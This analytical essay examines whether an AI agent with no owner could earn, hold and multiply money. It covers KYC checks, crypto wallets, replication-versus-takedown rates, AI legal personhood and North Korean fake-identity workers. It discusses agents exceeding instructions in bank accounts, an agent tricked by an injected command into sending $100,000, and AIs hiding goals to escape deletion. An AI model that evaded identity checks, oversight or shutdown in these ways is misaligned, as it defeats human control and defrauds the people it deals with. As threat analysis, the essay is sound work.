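Suppose an AI agent with no owner tries to use Upwork to find a client and collect a $600 fee for rewriting a company's old stock-control program. It may have to prove its identity before it can bid. Upwork accepts a passport, driving licence or other government photo ID, and may also ask for a short video call or a phone photo to confirm that the face on the document matches the profile. It doesn't check everyone at the start, but it may ask new freelancers, among others, and they have seven days to comply. Until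 they do, they can't send proposals or withdraw earnings, and in serious cases Upwork may return the money to the clients.

Upwork can also run the check later, when the agent already has work. *Identity and Location Verification*, a record from the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, quotes the clause that allows Upwork to verify accounts at registration "and periodically thereafter". The same clause allows Upwork to confirm that users own their financial accounts.

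Freelancers everywhere also have to file a US tax form with Upwork, because the company is based in the United States. Americans use Form W-9, which Upwork requires before they can withdraw anything. The form asks for a legal name and a taxpayer number, and without a valid number Upwork has to withhold tax from the earnings. The number can belong to a business, so a company could supply one for an agent's account. But as Xu (2026) points out in *The Agent Economy*, an agent inside a shell company or a trust still depends on human directors or beneficiaries.

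The names on the ID, the tax form and the withdrawal account must all match, so the agent would need the same person or company behind all three.

An agent that found its client elsewhere would avoid Upwork's checks but would still have to collect the $600. Card networks require businesses to be legally registered and have a tax number, according to Xu. The agents that Bottleneck Labs and Andon Labs set up to run businesses never faced this problem, because they started with bank accounts and accounts at Stripe, the payment processor.

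Banks have the least freedom to make exceptions. Marino and Juels (2025) explain in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that US rules require financial institutions to identify their customers and to use that knowledge to stop payments to or from anyone considered dangerous. These identity checks are often called "know your customer" (KYC) checks. A bank can also monitor an account after opening it, and halt payments or freeze the balance.

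An agent with no person or company behind it therefore can't collect the $600 in dollars unless it lies about its identity. Lying might work, since North Korean remote workers have passed identity checks under false names. Upwork reports that proposals from "bad-actor" freelancers fell by 82% in 2025, but it can count only those it detects.

### What platforms let an AI do

In August, Upwork (2026) announced that it had seen AI agents trying to log in on behalf of users who wanted to hire someone. It responded by opening an official connection through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI tools to use outside services. A freelancer's agent can now find suitable jobs, draft proposals, pass on clients' messages and submit finished work. Every connection runs through a user's authenticated account.

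ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) summarises the terms of the trial version in July. An agent could search for jobs and read profiles freely. It could also draft proposals and messages, but the user had to confirm each one before it was sent, and each had to carry a label disclosing the AI's involvement. The user had to log in to Upwork directly to sign a contract or move money, and was responsible for everything the agent did. Under these terms, an AI could do most of a freelancer's job but could not agree to the contract or take the money, the steps an independent agent would most need.

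AI agents that use Upwork's website without permission risk losing the account. The rule in Upwork's *Use bots and other automation properly* covers any program that acts on the site faster or more often than a person could, and penalties range from a warning to a permanent block. The rule is about using the website, so a freelancer doesn't break it by having an AI translate a contract and then uploading the translation by hand.

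Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) pays people small sums for tasks such as labelling pictures. Under its *acceptable use policy*, the site exists to sell human judgment, and Amazon may suspend or close the account of anyone who completes tasks with a bot.

Both companies can act only on automation they notice. An account that sends hundreds of proposals an hour is easy to notice, so the rules probably restrict large groups of agents much more than they restrict a single one.

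### Accounts and payment standards for agents

Payment companies want AI agents to spend money through them, and some have built accounts for agents. In September 2026 Ant International, the overseas affiliate of the Chinese payments company Ant Group, introduced Account for Agent. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes it as a business account that an AI agent can hold. The agent holds it only in the sense that an employee holds a company credit card. Ant checks the agent's identity and monitors its activity in real time, and the business can step in. If someone tricks the agent with a malicious prompt, or the agent misreads an instruction, Ant covers the whole loss.

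The American investment app Robinhood offers something similar, with separate funds, spending limits and a kill switch that cuts off the agent. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* notes that Robinhood's customers bear the risk. The separate funds and spending limits would also restrict how much money an agent could divert.

Ant International, Visa and Mastercard have begun work on a shared "Know-Your-Agent" framework, according to TechNode's *Ant International, Visa and Mastercard develop Know-Your-Agent framework for AI payments* (2026). If it catches on, an agent that no company vouches for may have more trouble paying for things.

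Several groups have also published payment standards, which are common rules for how an agent's software and a seller's software exchange a payment:

- The Agentic Mobile Protocol, from Ant, lets agents buy things through digital wallets. China Economic Review's *Ant to let AI agents shop via digital wallets* (2026) reports that it builds on a network connecting ten Asian wallets with 1.5 billion consumer accounts.
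- AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, comes from Google and a group of payment companies. It covers payments that agents start, including payments in cryptocurrency.
- x402 lets a website charge an agent in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. The agent asks for a page or some data, the website replies with a price, and the agent pays and receives it.

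The standards make very small payments practical. Xu says a typical payment processor charges at least 30 cents plus a percentage, so paying a tenth of a cent by card for one answer from a model makes no sense. Ant's system can settle payments as small as $0.000001.

These standards support premise 3 less than their names suggest. They move money between accounts or wallets, but an agent still needs its own account or wallet to receive money. Much of this work also concerns agents spending their owners' money in shops. An agent that does $600 programming jobs has little use for payments of a millionth of a dollar, and it still has to find a client who will pay it.

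### AI agents inside US bank accounts

In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that large US banks were finding unauthorised AI agents in their customers' accounts. Usually the customer had given the agent a username and password, which most banks forbid. In other cases, according to people familiar with the matter, agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

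Morgan Stanley began blocking outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restricted them. Most banks have allowed read-only access or are moving towards it, which would let an agent see a customer's balance and transactions but not move money. Budgeting apps such as Quicken already have this kind of access. Banks are also planning how to secure accounts and restore customers' access after a serious incident.

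The reports of agents exceeding their instructions come from unnamed sources, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Mills that the bank hadn't observed "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. Mills doesn't say how many cases there were or give an example of an agent taking money for itself. A bank might struggle to distinguish an agent that misunderstood a request to cancel a subscription from one acting on its own plans.

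The report is more convincing about a weakness in the banks' defences. Many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's actions, and one executive said it was a struggle to tell an authorised agent from one that had broken in. An identity check done when an account is opened doesn't show who is using it a year later. Panellists at an American Banker conference similarly warned that banks had built their fraud and identity defences for humans.

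This weakness is more useful to a diverting agent than to an independent one, because an agent that pays a firm's suppliers already has access to a real customer's account and doesn't need to open one. But the firm would have a record of each transfer, and if the money went to another bank account, that account would also have an identified holder.

### Wallets that need no identity

An agent can open a cryptocurrency wallet without proving who it is. Software generates two linked numbers, a public key and a private key. The public key produces an address to which anyone can send money, and the private key signs payments from that address. The computers that run the network check the signature and add the payment to a shared record, the blockchain. Whoever has the private key can spend the money, and nothing in this process checks whether the holder is a person.

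An AI agent with the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the money in it, though the law may not recognise the agent as the owner. Marino and Juels describe several products that let agents manage wallets, including AgentKit, from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Xu wants agents to become independent participants in the economy, but concedes that today's agents can't hold assets or receive payments directly, because a human always holds the legal identity, the bank account or the keys. The wallet products show that this claim is too sweeping about the keys.

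Qu and colleagues base their self-sovereign agent on such a wallet. The agent would spend the fees it earns directly on rented servers and on model time from services such as OpenRouter, so it wouldn't need a bank unless it needed dollars.

Keeping the money may be harder than receiving it. Nobody can reverse a mistaken payment on a blockchain, as a bank often can. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another agent, AIxbt, sent $100,000 of cryptocurrency to an attacker who had slipped it a command. A single error like these could put an independent agent out of business if it kept all its savings in one wallet.

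Clients can't reverse their payments either, so they may hesitate to pay an anonymous agent in advance. Xu's solution is a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds the client's money and releases it when the agent proves it has done the work. This suits tasks that a computer can check, such as a calculation, or perhaps code that has to pass a set of tests. But no simple program can decide whether a translated lease is accurate. On Upwork, a client who is unhappy with the translation can use its dispute process, but an agent working outside Upwork would have to find a judge that both sides trust.

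### Exchanges and frozen tokens

Most companies pay suppliers by card or bank transfer, so an agent that accepts only cryptocurrency loses clients that won't switch. A willing client that has only dollars must first convert them, normally at an exchange, and regulators commonly require exchanges to check customers' identities. The agent would face the same check when converting its earnings to dollars. According to Marino and Juels, however, some exchanges enforce these checks poorly and some countries hardly regulate exchanges.

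Major stablecoin issuers have also written their tokens' software so that they can block an address and freeze or confiscate its tokens. An agent that used bitcoin would avoid this risk, because bitcoin has no issuer, but bitcoin's price is less stable than a stablecoin's and can fall sharply just before a server bill is due.

A stablecoin issuer can freeze an AI's funds only if it knows which address holds them. Anyone can see the payments on most blockchains, but the addresses don't carry names, and it may be hard to tell whether an AI or a person controls one. Stablecoins remain popular for money laundering, which Marino and Juels take as a sign that the controls have limits. Those criminals leave victims or attract investigators, but an AI with satisfied clients might give an issuer no reason to look at its wallet.

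### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues divide the path to an independent agent into four levels. At each one, the agent becomes harder to stop.

| Level | What the agent can do | How people can stop it | Reached by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks, using accounts and compute from a human sponsor | End the program or cancel its access | Yes |
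| 2. Economically self-sustained | Control its own funds and earn at least its running costs | Shut down the server or account it depends on | Partly |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Rent new servers and start copies of itself on them | Remove copies faster than new ones start | Not by a self-funding agent |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Test and adopt changes to its own strategy, tools and code | Remove copies that change tactics in response | No |

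Level 2 requires an AI to control money and earn enough from its work to cover its costs. Many agents have wallets, but none has published complete accounts showing that it earns enough. Truth Terminal had the money, but its creator controlled what it did.

Qu and colleagues also mention Spore.fun, a project begun in 2024 in which agents reproduce and compete. It has some features of level 3, but most such systems depend on issuing meme coins (cryptocurrencies based on jokes), which Qu and colleagues consider too fragile a source of income. Issuing meme coins also isn't paid work for a client.

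An agent at level 2 can be rich and still disappear when a hosting company closes its account. To reach level 3 it has to spread across enough servers to survive such losses. Qu and colleagues express this as:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

The first term is the rate at which new copies start working, and the second is the rate at which companies or authorities remove them.

Money limits how fast the agents can add copies. In the earlier invented example, each agent earned enough to add one copy a year, and 100 agents took about 9.2 years to become a million. If copies survive an average of two years before being shut down, the growth rate halves and the same increase takes about 18 years. If they survive an average of only one year, the group doesn't grow at all. These figures leave out any savings lost when a copy is shut down, which would slow growth further.

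Companies that host these AI agents could stop a group with this profit margin by finding each agent within a year, on average. They would have to find the agents much faster if the group could double every month.

### Possible is different from common

One objection Qu and colleagues expect is that cloud providers, platforms and governments will prevent such agents from appearing. They reply that an agent can spread its copies across providers and countries and pay for them from its own wallet, so central control "affects prevalence, not existence".

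Self-sovereign agents will probably exist. Opening a wallet requires no permission and some hosts accept cryptocurrency, so if an agent can earn enough to cover its costs, somebody will eventually get one running. But the takeover argument depends on how common these agents become. A few agents covering their costs with small cryptocurrency jobs would meet the definition of a self-sovereign agent without having anything like the large sum that premise 4 requires. Identity checks, platform bans and frozen tokens could keep their funds that small indefinitely.

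Qu and colleagues answer that rare systems can still matter, citing early malware and botnets (networks of computers that criminals have secretly taken over). Botnets do show that something can start small and have large effects, but their operators didn't pay for the computers. An agent that grows through honest work has to pay for every server, so it would spread much more slowly.

Another objection is that developers have little reason to build something they can't control. Qu and colleagues think independence could increase profits, because platforms often suspend accounts or change their rules, and an agent that doesn't rely on any one platform would keep earning. That is a reason to make an agent independent of platforms, but not of its developer, who would need access to the wallet to collect the income. Their stronger answer is that some people would release an independent agent as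 an experiment, much as the inventor of Bitcoin released a currency, and one such person would be enough.

Legal liability has a similar weakness. It can deter a company with a name and assets, but Qu and colleagues point out that it does little against someone who releases an agent anonymously, or after a developer has lost control of one. Where there is nobody to sue, they suggest prevention, such as watching for unusual patterns in how software rents servers and asking for human confirmation in sensitive cases. This could catch agents that never use a bank, because they still need computers to run on. But ordinary companies also rent servers automatically, so most customers facing the extra checks would be legitimate.

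## Whether an AI can legally own what it earns, and whether it should

Having the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet doesn't make an AI agent the legal owner of the money in it. As Qu and colleagues point out, legal systems don't recognise AI software as an independent legal actor.

An owner can get help from the courts and the police. A human freelancer, for example, can sue a client who refuses to pay $600 for a finished program, and can go to the police if someone empties her account. An AI agent with only a private key can do neither, so it keeps only what it can protect by itself.

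### What makes a legal person

Legal personality is the capacity to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in one's own name. Adults have it, and so do companies, so a bakery's oven can belong to the company rather than to its shareholders. A legal person doesn't have to be conscious or even alive. In 2017 New Zealand gave legal personality to the Whanganui River, with human guardians to act for it.

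Lawmakers and courts haven't given software legal personality, and the law treats it as property. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that a company that owns an AI can therefore copy, change or delete it, and owns all the money the AI earns. They add that the company could promise the AI a share and then break the promise without penalty, as could anyone else who made a deal with the AI.

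Under a model law on electronic transactions that almost every US state has adopted, an AI can still form a contract with another program even if no human looks at it, but the contract binds the people or companies that use the programs.

Money that a diverting agent hides still belongs to the owner, who can ask a court to order its return. The law is less clear about an independent agent. If the police can trace the person who released it, that person may own its savings. If they can't, a court might treat the money as abandoned, and a finder or the state could claim it. But even someone who wins a claim can't collect bitcoin without the private key.

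### A company with no members

The law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a way around all this in a 2014 essay, *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*. A program can't own property, but a company can, and Bayern argued that American law lets a program control a company with no humans in it:

1. Someone sets up a limited liability company (LLC) and becomes its only member, or owner.
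2. That person writes an operating agreement, the company's internal rules, which commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person then leaves, and the company has no members.

If the company still exists after the third step, it can own money in a bank account and sign contracts, and the program decides how the company uses the money and which contracts it signs.

Whether an LLC can survive without members is disputed. Under a uniform LLC law that many states have adopted, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argued that the operating agreement can override this, because the 90-day rule isn't on the law's list of rules that an agreement may not change. In another version, two companies own each other, so neither ever lacks a member.

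The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that the statutes don't permit companies like these. He would rather the law treated an AI system as an agent of the people who use it, as an employee is of an employer, so that they are responsible for what it does.

Scherer's reading seems more likely to win in court. A grace period for a company that has lost its last owner, perhaps because the owner died and the heirs need time to take over, is a weak basis for letting a company run without owners forever. But a court will rule only if somebody sues, and a company that files its papers and pays its bills may give nobody a reason to.

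Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted Bayern's argument and found it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he warned that a program can use a company's identity to trade and grow rich without anyone knowing that it is a program. He argued that governments, especially in the United States, can't tell who controls the companies they register. If one state banned companies run by programs, such a company could move to another, and states that compete for registration fees have little reason to turn it away.

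LoPucki expected these companies to do best in crime, where having no human to punish is an advantage. An agent doing honest work would benefit more from having a company's legal name and tax number, which Upwork and the card networks ask for. A bank would still want to know which people own or control the company.

An agent could also persuade or pay someone to own an ordinary company on its behalf, which is simpler and needs no new interpretation of the law. But the company and everything in its account would legally belong to that person, who could take the money and shut the agent out.

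### State laws against AI personhood

Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws ruling out legal personality for AI before anyone could win it in court. The laws also exclude animals and features of the landscape, so they weren't aimed only at AI.

Ohio's much more detailed House Bill 469 would bar an AI from being a legal person, owning property, holding a leadership position in a business, marrying, or bearing liability, according to Strohacker (2025) in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, written for the state legislature. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI very broadly, to include any software that can simulate human-like functions such as learning or problem solving.

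The ban on leadership positions would block Bayern's route for companies under Ohio law. It would do little about a company registered elsewhere, which was LoPucki's point, and no ban on ownership can stop a program from using a private key. A ban on ownership would mainly affect money that the authorities can reach, such as a balance at a bank or an exchange. If a court gave that money to someone else, the AI would have no right to object.

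The bill's sponsor, Thad Claggett, chairs the House Technology and Innovation Committee, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. The bill went to that committee in October 2025. FastDemocracy's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* (2025) lists hearings that October and November but no vote in either chamber. The bill lapses if it hasn't passed by the end of 2026, when the session ends. Missouri legislators proposed a similar bill, HB 1462, which *Ohio Lawmaker Proposes Sweeping Ban on Marrying AI Programs, Granting Authorized Personhood* describes as part of the same movement.

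### Who owned Truth Terminal's money

The fortune attributed to the chatbot Truth Terminal began with gifts. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin in the summer of 2024, and strangers later gave it the joke cryptocurrency GOAT. Marino and Juels credit the bot's promotion of GOAT with raising the value of its holding to over $1 million.

Truth Terminal's creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallet, and the money almost certainly belonged legally to him or to an organisation acting for him. Some of the donors presumably wanted to make the bot itself rich, but a gift needs a recipient that can own things. People who want to provide for a cat have the same problem, so they leave the money to a human trustee, who must spend it on the cat. The BBC reported in October 2025 that Truth Terminal's supporters had done something similar by setting up a non-profit foundation to look after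 the bot until governments recognise AIs as legal persons.

If Ayrey had spent the whole fortune on himself, the donors might have had grounds to complain, but the bot would have had none.

### Rights as a way to keep the peace

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think the law should change to give AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them. Their reason is human safety, so their argument doesn't depend on whether AIs can suffer. They have in mind future AIs whose goals conflict with people's, that can plan around what people will do, and that are powerful enough to be dangerous but not to win a war without heavy losses.

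They describe the present situation as a game between humans and AIs, in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. An attack by humans includes shutting the AIs down or retraining them to have different goals, and an attack by AIs is anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their own goals. Each cell of the table lists the humans' payoff first.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
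|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If the AIs don't attack, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Humans therefore do better by attacking whatever the AIs do, and the same is true for the AIs. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

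Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary trade between humans and AIs. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for some compute to use as it likes. A court can enforce a deal of that size, as long as the AI has the right to sue and to keep what it receives. A court couldn't enforce a treaty between the two sides, because no court would be left if one side broke it and won. Threatening to punish AIs wouldn't deter them, since they already expect humans to shut them down.

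In their model, each trade gives both sides a payoff of 3, while a successful surprise attack gives the attacker 5,000. But an attack ends the game, and trades can be repeated. After 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

### How much trust the peace needs

The result depends on how much the players care about the future. Salib and Goldstein leave this out, and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That isn't always so. If each trade is worth only a fraction δ of the one before it, then trading forever is worth

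3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, an AI could discount the future by up to about 20% a year and still prefer trade. An AI that was more impatient, or that thought humans were fairly likely to cancel its rights within a few years, would prefer to attack however many trades it could make. The payoffs are invented, so the 20% means little in itself, but some limit of this kind would exist with any payoffs.

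Trade also has to be mutual. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even with rights, a player who expects an attack should attack first, since 1,000 is better than nothing. Suppose an AI expects peaceful trade to be worth V in total, and believes there is a probability q that humans will keep the peace. Trading is then worth qV to the AI, and attacking is worth 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q). Trading is better only if

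q > 1,000 / (V − 4,000)

If V is 10,000, the AI needs to think there is at least a 17% chance that humans will keep the peace, but if V is only 5,001, it needs to be 99.9% sure. So a large expected gain from trade makes peace fairly robust, while a gain just above the break-even point hardly helps. This is why Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, before AIs are dangerous. Humans would then be giving up something valuable without being forced to, which should make their peaceful intentions easier to believe.

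They also cite evidence that trade promotes peace among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on countries found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as linking it to conflict. These results are encouraging, but they may not apply to AIs, which could make a million copies of themselves and do people's jobs better than people can.

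That last difference matters because each side of a trade needs something to offer. Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to argue that humans would still have something to offer AIs. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it. An AI could be better than people at everything and still hire them, to save its own time for more valuable work. Salib and Goldstein concede that this argument fails if AIs run short of something humans need to live, such as energy. Keeping a human alive would then use resources worth more to an AI than the human's work.

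### Bargaining with an AI that keeps growing

Goldstein is less hopeful in his own paper, *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies a standard theory of why wars happen. The theory starts from the fact that war destroys things. Suppose humans and AIs want the same resources, a war would destroy 20% of them, and each side has an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 80% = 40% of the resources to each side. Both would do better by splitting the resources evenly without a war, so in theory they should make a deal.

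Deals fail when the two sides disagree about who would win. If AIs put their chances at 70% and humans put theirs at 80%, the AIs will want at least 56% of the resources and the humans at least 64%, which adds up to 120%. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AIs. Nobody has fought a war like this before, tests of AI ability are a poor guide to military strength, and many people will find it hard to imagine losing to software.

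Deals also fail when one side is getting stronger. Suppose AIs have a 10% chance of winning a war this year but will have a 90% chance next year. The same amount of resources is available each year, and whoever wins a war now takes both years' supply, less the 20% that the war destroys. If humans fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 80% = 72% of each year's resources, or 144% of one year's. If they make peace, the AIs could offer them everything this year but only 28% next year, because by then the AIs could expect 72% from a war and wouldn't accept less. Humans would get at most 128% over the two years, so they do better by attacking now. AIs that foresee this have a reason to attack first.

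The AIs could promise to stay generous next year, but humans would have no way to hold them to it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that the same kind of commitment problem underlies both preventive wars, which a declining power starts before its rival grows too strong, and pre-emptive attacks. Goldstein adds that sudden jumps in strength are the most dangerous, because the sides may be able to renegotiate if the change is gradual.

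Some bargains between humans and AIs change which side is stronger. Goldstein's example is a right for AIs to improve themselves, which would give them some extra power even if it were limited. A right to own property has a similar problem. If AIs can keep their earnings and spend them on compute, every year of peaceful trade makes them stronger, and humans who foresee this have a reason to end the arrangement early.

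Goldstein still recommends giving AIs property and contract rights, because trade makes peace more valuable to both AIs and humans. He also wants better measurement of what AIs can do and limits on how fast their abilities grow. By his own theory, the limits seem more important than the rights, since rights without limits could speed up the shift in power.

### Would AIs trade or fight?

Matthew Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) relies on the same theory of war but reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. Barnett expects AIs with goals of their own to appear before any AI is strong enough to take over the world. As long as humans can delete or retrain such an AI at any time, it has good reason to hide its goals and try to escape. If it could own property and make contracts, it could pursue most goals openly.

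Barnett's example is an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. Stealing them or starting a war would probably get it shut down, and it would then get no more paperclips. If it can earn money, it can buy them instead. Barnett accepts that these rights wouldn't deter an AI that wanted to steal for its own sake, but he thinks few AIs would be like that. He would combine the rights with technical controls on AIs.

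A reader replied to Barnett that letting AIs own property would only change which rules they have a reason to break. An AI that can own property gets more paperclips than one that can't, but one that can also secretly release a pandemic might get more still. The reader imagined an AI in a contract with people who were managing their side of it badly. If the AI expected to double its wealth if they died, and had a 40% chance of being caught killing them, it might well take the risk. It couldn't negotiate openly without revealing the threat. The reader also thought that most people obey the law largely because they want to fit in, and saw no reason to expect that of AIs.

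Barnett answered that people also have conflicting aims but mostly live in peace because their institutions make cooperation worthwhile. He is right that different goals don't make violence inevitable. But the reader's objection is strong when a crime is profitable and hard to detect. Property rights don't make such crimes easier to detect, but they do give the AI more to lose if it is caught, which should deter some crimes but not all.

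Even if Barnett is right about violence, humans might not stay in charge. His *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025) describes a peaceful future in which humans lose much of their relative share of wealth, power and decision-making to AIs. He distinguishes this from a future in which AIs rob people or take away their rights. But if people could no longer reverse the change, it would still be the kind of takeover that the five premises lead to, even though it involved no war and possibly no crime.

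### Getting rich within the law

Salib and Goldstein take seriously the worry that rights would give AIs the means to win a war against humans. In their scenario, an AI with moderate power trades peacefully, uses its earnings to become much more powerful, and attacks when it no longer fears losing or needs human trade. They think this risk is unlikely to outweigh the benefits of rights, because in their model such an AI would have attacked anyway, so rights might postpone the war and make it worse but couldn't make it more likely.

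This depends on the assumption that humans and AIs without rights are heading for war. If people can control AIs by monitoring them and limiting what they can do, giving them rights creates a new danger. Salib and Goldstein reply that AIs weak enough to control wouldn't become dangerous by getting some money. They add that an AI that lacked only money could try to get it without rights, by making promises to people or copying itself across the internet.

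But all 15 businesses that AIs started in Andon Labs' latest test lost money, even though humans had provided the bank accounts. An agent with no human behind it can't honestly pass an identity check. Legal personality might help such an agent more than a better model would, because the agent could then open an account in its own name, lease servers and sue a hosting company that cut it off.

Salib and Goldstein would give AIs duties along with the rights. AIs might need human oversight before improving their own abilities, and the law could forbid them to invest in weapons or political influence. They might also have to record what they use compute for and give regulators copies of their model files. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI pursue power, because a step towards power may do no immediate harm.

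These duties don't fully address the argument about earnings. In Karnofsky's version, the AIs grow powerful by running more copies, which don't have to be any cleverer than the original. A group of bookkeeping agents might spend its profits on servers for more bookkeeping agents without breaking any of the rules. A limit on how much compute an AI can own or rent would deal with that, though regulators would need to know which companies and accounts belonged to the same group.

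Salib and Goldstein expect that people would quickly agree to take the rights back if AIs did something frightening, such as attempting a takeover and failing. That seems plausible after an attack, but it is less convincing if AIs slowly get richer through good work, because nothing frightening may ever happen and many people's jobs and savings could come to depend on them.

### Who pays for the damage

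Legal personality could also protect the people behind an AI from liability. Suppose a developer registers a tax-advice agent as a legal person and gives it $5,000. The agent makes the same mistake in thousands of returns, which costs its clients a million dollars. If the agent alone is liable, the clients can recover $5,000 between them, while the developer keeps any profits the agent has already paid out.

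At present the clients would pursue the developer or whoever ran the agent. Qu and colleagues cite a Florida case in which a federal judge in 2025 allowed a product liability claim to proceed against a chatbot's developers, after a teenager who had used the chatbot died by suicide. Claggett's bill would keep liability for harm that an AI causes with the user or developer. He told Route Fifty (*What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, 2025) that courts should be able to hold the human responsible and not "some machine that somebody hid behind".

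That works as long as there is a user or developer to find. For independent agents, Qu and colleagues suggest a limited legal personality, mainly so that someone can sue the agent. Courts could freeze or seize its funds, and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond before doing business. People who helped release the agent or profited from it would still be liable.

An agent that had escaped or was hiding would probably not register for any of this. For agents that did register, a bond would pay for damage, and it would also slow growth if every new copy had to deposit its own. In the earlier invented example, where an agent makes $5,000 a year and adding another costs $5,000, a $20,000 bond per copy would cut the growth rate from 100% a year to 20%.

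## North Korea's hidden remote workers as a precedent

An AI agent that can't register for work under its own name could use somebody else's, as thousands of North Koreans already do. They get remote jobs in software and other computer work by pretending to be from countries such as the US, Japan or Ukraine. Most of their pay goes to the North Korean government, which spends some of it on weapons. This is the closest real case to what the takeover argument describes, because hidden white-collar workers are earning money for a purpose their employers would never support.

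Lying about who they are is fraud, but the work itself is usually real. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) describes a 15-person outfit in the Chinese city of Dandong that builds gambling websites, typically for $5,000 each plus a monthly maintenance fee. Other North Koreans worked on animation projects for companies including Amazon and HBO Max. (The team consists of 11 countries that track breaches of UN sanctions on North Korea, or the DPRK.)

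### How many workers, and how much they earn

The UN Security Council gave all countries until December 2019 to send home North Koreans who were earning income there. According to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, 1,000 to 2,000 North Korean IT workers were still abroad in early 2025, most of them in China, and another 450 to 1,200 were working from North Korea. The team estimates that they brought in $350–800 million in 2024, slightly less than the year before. The Block's *US sanctions DPRK IT facilitators over crypto transactions in $800 million scheme* (2026) reports that the US Treasury uses the top of that range. Radio Free Asia's *100,000 North Koreans work abroad, earning US$500 million a year* reports an earlier estimate by a UN panel.

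| Estimate | Workers | Yearly revenue | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel, reported by Radio Free Asia | about 4,000 | $250–600 million | $63,000–150,000 |
| Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team | 1,450–3,200 | $350–800 million | $109,000–552,000 |

The last column shows the range of revenue per worker, from the lowest revenue divided by the larger workforce to the highest revenue divided by the smaller one.

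Managers expect each worker to bring in at least $10,000 a month, and the average is about the same, which comes to $120,000 a year. At that rate, even 3,200 workers would earn $384 million a year. To reach $800 million, North Korea would need more than twice as many workers or more than twice the earnings per worker. Both are possible, since the monitoring team calls its headcount conservative and the best workers can make $100,000 a month. But $120,000 a year seems the safest figure for an ordinary worker.

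That is still a lot of money for North Korea. North Korean labourers in Russia earn an average of about $7,500 a year, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), so one IT worker brings in as much money as 16 labourers. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) estimates that the government takes 85–90% of the IT workers' revenue.

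Some of the money can be traced to the arms industry. SC Media's *North Korea’s IT worker scheme funds Russia’s war effort, report finds* (2026) reports that the security firm DTEX traced $1.97 million, over three months, through a sanctioned North Korean defence company. Another company, Ryugyong, runs a team of IT workers and tries to buy drone parts, probably partly with the team's wages. But the wages also pay for building projects and consumer goods, and nobody outside North Korea seems to know how much goes to weapons.

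### Christina Chapman's house

Christina Chapman of Arizona helped North Koreans get jobs at 309 US companies, including a major television network, an aerospace manufacturer and a carmaker. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), the scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans and brought in more than $17 million, or about $250,000 per identity and $55,000 per company. Chapman kept the companies' laptops at her house so the work would seem to come from the United States, and she passed the wages on. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison.

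She charged the North Koreans $176,850, according to Fortune (2025), which is only about 1% of the $17 million. The judge ordered her to pay that same amount.

The case also shows how badly employers' identity checks worked. In a more recent case, prosecutors accuse two Americans of helping North Koreans earn over $3 million from about 70 companies, beginning in 2019. IANS's *US busts North Korean IT network, 14 charged* (2026) says the operation ended around July 2025, while Greig's *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (2026) says it ended in 2026, so it lasted at least six years. But workers in Chapman's scheme mostly failed to get jobs at two US government agencies, so stricter checks might well have kept them out of more companies.

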